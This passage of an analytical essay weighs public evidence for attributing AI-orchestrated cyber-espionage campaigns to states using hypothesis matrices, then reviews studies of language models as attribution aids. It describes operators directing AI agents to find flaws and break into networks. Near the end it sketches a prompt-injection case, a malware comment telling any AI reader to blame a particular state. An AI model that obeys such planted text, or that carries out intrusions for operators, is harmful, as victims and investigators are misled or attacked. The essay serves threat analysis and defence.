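Anthropic's full report states that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, and the blog post published the same day adds that the company assessed this "with high confidence". Two weeks later, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) repeated that confidence level when it invited Anthropic to testify. In the paperwork for that hearing, Graham (2025), who heads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, called the campaign "CCP-sponsored", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. None of these statements came with further public evidence.

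MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* is more cautious, describing a "likely China nexus espionage actor". "Nexus" means only some connection with China, which is a weaker claim than state sponsorship. MITRE took its account of the group's techniques almost entirely from Anthropic's report, so its entry is not a second investigation.

In September 2026 Anthropic referred back to "a suspected state-sponsored campaign". It did not explain the new word. The change may mean nothing, since Anthropic also writes of "suspected state-sponsored groups" in general in the same report, but readers can't tell whether it has become less sure. A minister considering sanctions would read "high confidence" and "suspected" quite differently.

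### A matrix for GTG-1002

This matrix applies ACH to the public evidence. The ratings are illustrative and use the same scale as the aircraft example.

| Evidence | Chinese state service | Contractor for that service | Chinese criminals | Another state posing as China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlaps with earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Targets that fit the Ministry of State Security's goals | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
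| Office hours and free weekends | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Quiet Chinese holiday | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Free tools, and access handed to other teams | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Use of a closely watched American model | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **−1** | **0** | **−3** | **0** |

The first three rows count mildly against criminals, who could keep office hours and might want the same companies' data, but would be less likely to do all of this at once. The tools and the handover don't help distinguish between the hypotheses, because anyone can download the tools and criminals also sell access. The holiday scores 0 in every column because each hypothesis involves people who live in China or are pretending to. It would count against a team outside China that wasn't pretending to be there, but the matrix doesn't include that possibility.

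The last row comes from Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, who told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group would more naturally have built its own tool than used Claude, where an American company was likely to catch it. Saade concluded that the group wanted to be seen, perhaps as a message to Washington. An impostor would also have wanted to be seen, and a contractor may simply have bought the best tool available. Only the state service therefore gets a minus, which puts it behind the other two.

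The choice of an American product probably shouldn't count as a minus. In 2026 investigators found several other Chinese-speaking operators who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with no obvious intent to send Washington a message, so the choice now looks ordinary. Without that minus, the state service, the contractor and the impostor all score zero.

The tie between the state service and the contractor does not weaken Anthropic's claim, because "state-sponsored" covers both. But nothing in the public evidence counts against the impostor hypothesis, so an analyst has to judge it by its prior probability. There are few known cases of one state posing as another, and this impostor would have had to deceive Anthropic as well as the victims. Chinese sponsorship is therefore the most probable explanation, but largely because of what people believed before the case. MITRE's "likely"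 fits the public evidence better than "high confidence" does.

The undisclosed evidence would have to fill three gaps. To weaken the criminal hypothesis further, it would have to show specific overlaps, such as a server that only a state group had used. Evidence against an impostor would have to be something a forger could not have copied from published research, such as an unpublished habit or a mistake in how the operators set up their accounts. Showing sponsorship would require instructions or payment from an official, or the identity of the teams that took over the access. Anthropic already had some evidence of that handover, so this may be the best place to look.

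A reviewer sworn to secrecy could examine all this, as members of the proposed attribution consortium would. The reviewer should also ask where each item came from. Anthropic worked with the authorities during its investigation, and if a government supplied part of the evidence, its agreement with the attribution would be weaker corroboration than it seemed.

### The hotel Wi-Fi intrusions

Outsiders had more information for checking the attribution in the Russian espionage case, which Anthropic calls GTG-20006. The group broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and redirected guests to its own servers, where fake repair instructions or updates installed malware.

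Microsoft (2026) had described what appears to be the same operation on 31 July, under the name CaptiveCrunch, and blamed a group it calls Storm-2945. The two accounts share small details that would be unlikely to match if these were different people. Anthropic lists malware called CloudSyncSvc, and Microsoft found malware that installed itself as "Cloud Sync Service", which the operators managed from a web page titled "CloudSync Console". Both companies describe malware that stopped the victim's security software from updating, and both saw the group trick people into approving its access to their Microsoft accounts.

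Microsoft also published the kinds of details that Anthropic had withheld in the GTG-1002 case. It listed domains, server addresses and file fingerprints, with the date it first saw each, and provided searches that defenders could run on their own networks. Another security company, ReliaQuest, had reported part of the activity a week earlier.

All this is good evidence that the operation happened and that one group ran it. The link to the Russian government is less direct. Microsoft considers Storm-2945 part of Midnight Blizzard, its name for APT29, which the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Microsoft cites similar phishing methods, email theft methods and targets, and the use of messaging apps to approach victims. It also noticed a resemblance to an operation by Forest Blizzard, its name for APT28, which belongs to a different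 Russian service, but it chose Midnight Blizzard without giving a probability for either.

Anthropic's agreement adds little to that last step. The company writes that its attribution "is consistent with public reporting" that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, so it may be relying on Microsoft's conclusion. Microsoft also thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for their help with the investigation. An analyst should count the Microsoft and Anthropic reports as separate sightings of the malware, but not as independent attributions to the SVR.

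### An exploit workshop run by students

Another case from September 2026 would probably have fooled an analyst who had evidence only from the victims' networks. GTG-10007 was a group of Chinese-speaking operators who had Claude search around the clock for unknown flaws in security products. One of their automated workflows found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. The group scouted foreign government networks in the Middle East, Europe and South-East Asia. It also ran 13 AI agents that collected public material on subjects such as military doctrine, and a related system wrote up the results in the style of intelligence reports.

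Anthropic identified two of the operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan province, although the operation looked like the work of a state service. One had interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin. Anthropic calls the operation espionage and notes that the collection matched state intelligence priorities, but it does not claim that a state sponsored it.

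The group's choice of victims also depends on which records an analyst consults. It targeted about fifty organisations around the world, yet Anthropic writes that the operators concentrated their hands-on work "exclusively on domestic China victims". A Chinese intelligence service would have less reason to rob Chinese companies. Students who wanted practice, money or an impressive job application might well do so. (Anthropic also reports that the group took citizens' records from a South-East Asian government agency, and does not explain how this fits with the hands-on work being domestic. Perhaps the AI did it largely unattended.)

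The case suggests adding a column to the GTG-1002 matrix for skilled people who work independently and hope to sell their results to a company or ministry, or to be hired by one. Such people could choose the same targets as the Ministry of State Security because they want to work for it. Activity during regular office hours would be evidence against the operators being students, but weaker evidence against their being employees of a small security firm.

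Anthropic does not explain how it identified the undergraduates, though the level of detail suggests good evidence. A claim about a particular internship is easier to refute than one about "a Chinese state-sponsored group", but without names, only Anthropic, the employers and perhaps the university could refute this one.

### Files on open servers

Outsiders can check attributions much better when operators expose their own files. In June 2026 Hunt.io, a company that scans the internet for attackers' servers, found one whose contents anyone could browse. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026) describes 2,431 files, including stolen data, attack scripts, fake login pages and logs of the AI's work. The operators had broken into government systems in Thailand and Afghanistan and into two companies in Taiwan.

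They used Claude Code to run commands and track the work, but a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek did the reasoning. If that model answered the prompts, Anthropic may have had little or nothing in its own logs, which would make the exposed server a better source than Anthropic.

Hunt.io published the server addresses and file fingerprints, so other researchers could follow its steps. Yet it claimed less about who was responsible than Anthropic had in the GTG-1002 case. The notes were in Simplified Chinese, the 13 related servers were in Hong Kong, and the targets fitted Chinese interests, but the company did not name a group. Its caution was reasonable because the operators had also attacked payment and billing companies, targets that suit criminals at least as well as spies.

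SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) dropped the word "suspected" and described a spying campaign by "Chinese actors". Hunt.io was more cautious. When it reported a separate campaign in September, in *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026), it called the earlier intruder "a Chinese-speaking operator". That label describes the evidence more exactly, since millions of people outside China read and write Simplified Chinese.

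Two similar finds show how little an operator's language and tools reveal about who they work for. CloudSEK, another security company, found the exposed files of a Chinese-speaking operator who ran Claude Code and other AI agents as a hacking crew. The operator was after money, much of it from cryptocurrency firms. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a lone operator in the Chinese city of Zhuhai whose AI agent had accidentally put the operator's whole home folder online. Most of this operator's attacks were opportunistic, but one targeted a Malaysian government body for days. An analyst in Malaysia who saw only that intrusion could easily have suspected the Chinese state.

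The Zhuhai case also shows how an outside finding and provider logs can be checked against each other. The operator had reached Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex through a relay to make the activity harder to trace. The operator had also limited the storage of Codex's replies, so Unit 42 recovered no Codex conversations. That setting did not affect OpenAI's own safety records. OpenAI confirmed that its systems had refused requests and, before Unit 42 contacted the company, had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign.

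These cases are not a fair sample, because they involve operators careless enough to leave their files open, and a state service may train its staff to be more careful. An analyst can't use them to estimate what share of Chinese-speaking Claude Code users work for the state, but they do show that the share is well below 100%.

### Russian comments, French targets

On 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported on a system it named exploit_agent. Google believes the system carried out the first attack that AI ran from start to finish without human intervention (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Whenever a software maker released a patch, the system compared the old and new code, identified the flaw, and attacked machines that did not yet have the patch.

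The system combined leading commercial models with models on the operators' own machines, so any one provider's logs would have been incomplete. Nobody outside the group would have had logs of the local models. Google did have the operators' code and a server holding data from their victims. The code contained comments in Russian, including an instruction to put API keys in a configuration file and not in a chat. The victims were mostly French websites in media, entertainment and education.

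An analyst who sees a Russian-speaking group attack French media might think of TV5Monde, where APT28 turned out to be responsible. France has since accused Russia of other intrusions, so the analyst might start with a fairly high prior for a Russian service. Google did not name a group or a state.

That was the right decision on this evidence. The note about API keys looks like a practical instruction to a colleague, so it is decent evidence that somebody in the group read Russian. But some criminals also read Russian, as do people in several countries besides Russia. Entertainment and education websites are not obvious targets for a spy agency. The operators also had a script that deleted other attackers' backdoors from the machines they broke into, which suggests they were competing for any vulnerable machine more than pursuing a particular victim. In an ACH matrix, the Russian comments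 would score 0 under both the Russian spy agency and Russian-speaking gang hypotheses, and the choice of websites would count mildly against the spy agency.

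## Can AI systems do the hypothesis testing?

An ACH matrix with 40 pieces of evidence and five hypotheses needs 200 ratings, and analysts now have little time to make them during an intrusion. When Balassone and colleagues simulated attacks on a company network, the AI attackers won within two or three hours.

Speed is a better argument for automating defence than for automating attribution. Defenders have to shut out an intruder within hours, whoever it is, while governments often take months or years to name a state. Analysts could still use an early shortlist of suspects, because it suggests what the intruder may do next and which old cases to reread.

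### How AURA picks a suspect

Rani and Shukla (2025), in *AURA*, describe a system that passes a case through a chain of language-model programs:

1. One model reads the analyst's question or a report and extracts the TTPs, indicators of compromise, malware, tools and dates.
2. Another makes the question more precise, for example by replacing "this group" with a name from earlier in the conversation.
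3. A search program looks through 2,199 past threat reports, cut into short passages. It turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and retrieves the passages with the most similar numbers.
4. A model checks whether those passages are relevant. If they aren't, the system searches the web.
5. A final model compares the evidence with the passages, names the likeliest threat group, a runner-up and the probable country, and writes a justification.

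Rani and Shukla tested AURA with web search switched off, using 30 reports chosen to postdate the models' training data. With GPT-4o as the final model, AURA ranked the right group first in 63% of cases and in the top two in 73%. It ranked the right country first in 87%.

That is far better than guessing among more than 150 known groups. But with only 30 reports, the true rate could be from about 45% to 78%. The scoring was also generous, because one right answer in three attempts was enough. The score for countries is less impressive than it looks, because a few countries account for most published attributions.

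Given the evidence from a report on APT28, AURA ranked APT29 first because that group targets governments and embassies, uses phishing and logs in with stolen accounts. Its justification then gave much the same description of APT28. Heuer designed ACH to prevent this error of treating evidence that fits several suspects as support for one. AURA has no step that rates each piece of evidence against each suspect, and Rani and Shukla acknowledge that its justifications don't weigh the evidence. They had GPT-4o grade the justifications, which scored 8.87 out of 10 for fluency, but GPT-4o was given only the text and could not check whether it was right.

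AURA also chooses from a list of known groups, so it can't return "an impostor" or "a runaway AI agent". The test evidence came from finished reports, whose writers had usually decided whom to blame before they chose what to include, so a victim's raw logs would be much harder to attribute.

### Unreliable readers

Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* that earlier tests were too easy. Those tests mostly used texts of about 20 to 100 words, whereas Mezzi and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 on 350 real reports averaging 3,009 words. The models extracted the right group name from 87–89% of the reports, but got both the group and the starting date right in only 72–77%. When given a group's name and description and asked for its country, they were wrong 22–30% of the time.

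GPT-4o's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. The two differed by an average of 19 percentage points when identifying a group's country, and by 38 when the prompt included solved examples. The evidence of inconsistency is weaker. Over ten repetitions, average scores varied by no more than about two points for reading reports and six for recalling facts. But an average can stay steady while individual answers change, so these figures don't show how often a model would blame two different groups for the same intrusion.

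Newer models do better, but it is hard to say by how much. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) compares two tests of attribution, CTI-Bench and AthenaBench.

| Model | CTI-Bench, exact group | CTI-Bench, related groups also count | AthenaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 86% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86% | 94% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 | 44% | 70% | 0% |

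CTI-Bench replaces the group's name in a report with a placeholder and asks the model to identify the group. In one question, about a file named "Indian Army Recruitment", Llama 3.3 answered Transparent Tribe when the official answer was SideCopy. One scoring rule marks this wrong, and the other gives credit because the groups are related. GPT-5.4 scored 86% on one test and 33% on another, and partial credit explains only 12 points of that 53-point gap. The rest presumably comes from differences in the questions and in how each test treats a group's alternative names. A company that advertises "86% accuracy at attribution" therefore gives its customers very little information unless it also names the test and the scoring rule.

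False flags seem harder for models than ordinary cases. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 linked evidence to the right threat actor 89% of the time. On detecting false flags it scored 0.68, on a scale where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms, and seven other general-purpose models scored between 0.44 and 0.67. The two tasks use different measures, so the gap is only suggestive. The paper also describes the kind of mistake a forger would try to cause, in which a system attributed suspicious traffic to the QakBot malware because the indicators looked similar, although the servers belonged to a different malware family, IcedID.

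### Models that use structured techniques

No published study appears to have tested whether ACH makes a language model's attributions more accurate. The closest is *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which gave 15 models 988 cases with the conclusions removed. Half the subjects were investigative (accidents, computer failures and company finances) and half were scientific. The models had to propose hypotheses worth pursuing, once directly and once with a library of 12 structured techniques to choose from, including ACH. Another model judged the answers in pairs, and its rankings closely matched those of human experts.

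The techniques raised the share of comparisons that Kimi K2.5 won from 12% to 21%, but lowered Claude Opus 4.6's from 72% to 57%. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the model. Their ratings suggest it also depends on the task. The techniques raised the average ratings of 11 of the 15 models in the investigative subjects, where models could list several hypotheses, but of only three models in the scientific subjects, where each submitted only one.

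Attribution is closer to the investigative cases, so this evidence is more encouraging than most of the experiments on people. But the judge assessed whether the hypotheses were varied and well supported, not which one was true, and the models were not required to use ACH. Some models also listed several good explanations in their reasoning but left most of them out of the answer. An analyst should therefore make the model report every hypothesis it considered, as Heuer's step 7 requires of people, because the answer may otherwise omit the possibility of a false flag.

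A more modest use is to let the model prepare the matrix for a person. In *GroundWork* (2026), a model retrieves evidence about two competing forecasts and rates how each item bears on both. In an example about dependence on China for magnets, the matrix helped show that the judgement depended on how fast domestic and allied factories could expand. This demonstration did not measure whether the ratings were right.

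### Models that estimate likelihoods

Models make some of the same mistakes with probabilities as people do. In a test described in *AutoDiscovery* (2025), GPT-4o gave a 96% probability to the claim that health strongly predicts lifespan, then 51% after reading 25 facts in favour and 25 against. The researchers' formula for combining the prior with the new evidence gave 74%. Under the odds form of Bayes' rule, equally strong and independent facts on each side would have cancelled out and left the probability at 96%. By either method, GPT-4o had dropped its prior, as most of the British analysts using ACH did.

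Extreme probabilities are a more serious problem. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that, on a question about pilots and flight attendants, Claude and GPT-4o gave the evidence a probability of zero under one hypothesis in more than 90% of their answers, compared with about 24% for people. If an analyst accepted a probability of zero for the evidence under a false-flag hypothesis, no later evidence could raise that hypothesis's probability above zero.

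*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) finds that models still generally violate Bayes' rule when they update their beliefs within a conversation, but that they could already make complex updates with suitable tools. The obvious remedy is to leave the arithmetic to ordinary software, as *LEAP* (2026) does. A model first estimates the prior without seeing any evidence. It then judges each item of evidence without seeing the other items or the current probability, and the software combines the results. This keeps the prior from influencing the likelihoods, which human analysts find very hard to do.

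A model that sees one clue at a time can't detect that two clues have the same source. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a method that shows the model the earlier evidence but hides the current probability. The method can also raise each likelihood to a power below one, which weakens evidence that may overlap. Suppose three clues each favour state A by 4 to 1. If they are independent, they favour A by 64 to 1 together, but if one leaked toolkit explains all three, the right figure is 4 to 1. Raising each likelihood to the power of one half gives 8 to 1. The researchers chose their power using the sample they were studying, but attribution analysts rarely have a set of solved cases they could use to choose one.

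### Inherited answers

Language models learn about threat groups mainly from what companies and governments have published, including their mistakes. A model trained only on reports from before 2019 would have learned that the Neuron tool belonged to Turla, and would probably have blamed Russia for an Iranian break-in that used it. It might have written a convincing justification with references. If companies publish such answers, later models will learn from them, as human analysts already learn from old attributions.

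In *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate*, Adamov and Carlsson (2025) used ChatGPT and other programs to analyze a 2022 attack on Ukrainian government bodies. Technical and intelligence reports had already attributed the attack to Ember Bear, a group in Russia's GRU. The programs found overlaps with Sandworm, another GRU group, but pointed to Ember Bear, especially when ChatGPT received extra training or additional intelligence. This suggests that AI can reach a known answer when people supply material that points to it. It is weaker evidence for Adamov and Carlsson's view that AI can solve the attribution problem with proper training.

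In *CyLens* (2025), GPT-4o scored 40% on naming threat actors, while two much smaller models tailored to threat intelligence scored 80% and 84%. We can't tell from these scores whether specialised training made the smaller models better at reading the evidence or taught them whom security companies usually blame.

Most of the tests can't either, because their answer keys come from published attributions. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) gives top marks for accuracy to an answer that perfectly reflects the original article. *APTInvestBench* (2026) also takes its labels from the source reports, and in one case uses an attribution that the report described as tentative.

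A company that chooses a model by how often it agrees with published attributions could buy the worse one. Suppose, for illustration, that published attributions are right in 80 of 100 cases. A model that repeats all of them scores 100% but is right only 80% of the time. A model that repeats the 80 correct attributions and 10 of the wrong ones, but identifies the real culprit in the other 10 cases, scores 90% and is right 90% of the time.

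Running more copies of the same model doesn't help with inherited errors. If a model learned a false attribution in training, every copy may repeat it. Models from different companies may share the error too, because they were trained on many of the same reports. Averaging answers doesn't remove a shared error, whether they come from models or human analysts.

Automated systems are also open to a kind of deception that does not work on people. Mezzi and colleagues deliberately left out attacks on the model, such as instructions hidden in its input. This is a serious gap for attribution, because the intruder wrote part of the evidence. For example, an intruder could put a comment in malware telling any AI reader to blame state B, which would not fool a person but might influence a carelessly designed automated system.

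### The same analyst, a thousand times

Defenders of automation can fairly reply to the charge of bias that bias is much easier to measure in a model than in a human analyst. Researchers can run a model on the same case file a thousand times, changing one thing each time, while an analyst who has read the file can't forget it and start again.

Changing the order of the evidence is the clearest test of a model, because any consistent difference in its answers is an error. Cheikes and colleagues recruited 24 people for their experiment on the effect of early evidence. An agency could repeat the experiment on its model in an afternoon, using its own cases.

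Hiding the names of states and groups tests whether a model's expectations about them affect its attribution. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) tested the effect of names by having four AI models score strategies for defending computer networks. A poor strategy labelled "optimal defender" often scored at least as well as the best one. The equivalent test in attribution would give a model the same case twice, first naming the group as Lazarus and then as "Group 7".

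Masking a case is hard because a model may recognise it from its details. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) found that models could keep favouring members of their own group after the group labels were hidden, because they remembered who belonged to which group. The favouritism fell to about zero only when the candidates also had new random names. Similarly, a file that mentions a film studio and a comedy about North Korea's leader would identify the Sony case even if someone deleted "Lazarus", and removing the film would also remove evidence.

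A model may rate state A as more likely when given A's name because of A's real record of similar intrusions, which is a legitimate prior rather than bias. Analysts can separate the two by stating that record in the masked file, for example as "Group 7 carried out 12 of the last 40 break-ins at aircraft makers". If the real name still changes how the model rates a code comment or a server address, and nothing known about the group explains the change, the change is bias.

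No published study appears to have run these tests on a realistic set of state attributions. Passing them would show that a model is consistent, but a consistent model can still blame the wrong state every time. Testing accuracy requires cases with known culprits, such as those from the hacking contest that Nunes and colleagues used, or simulated intrusions in which the researchers know who gave the orders and which traces they planted.
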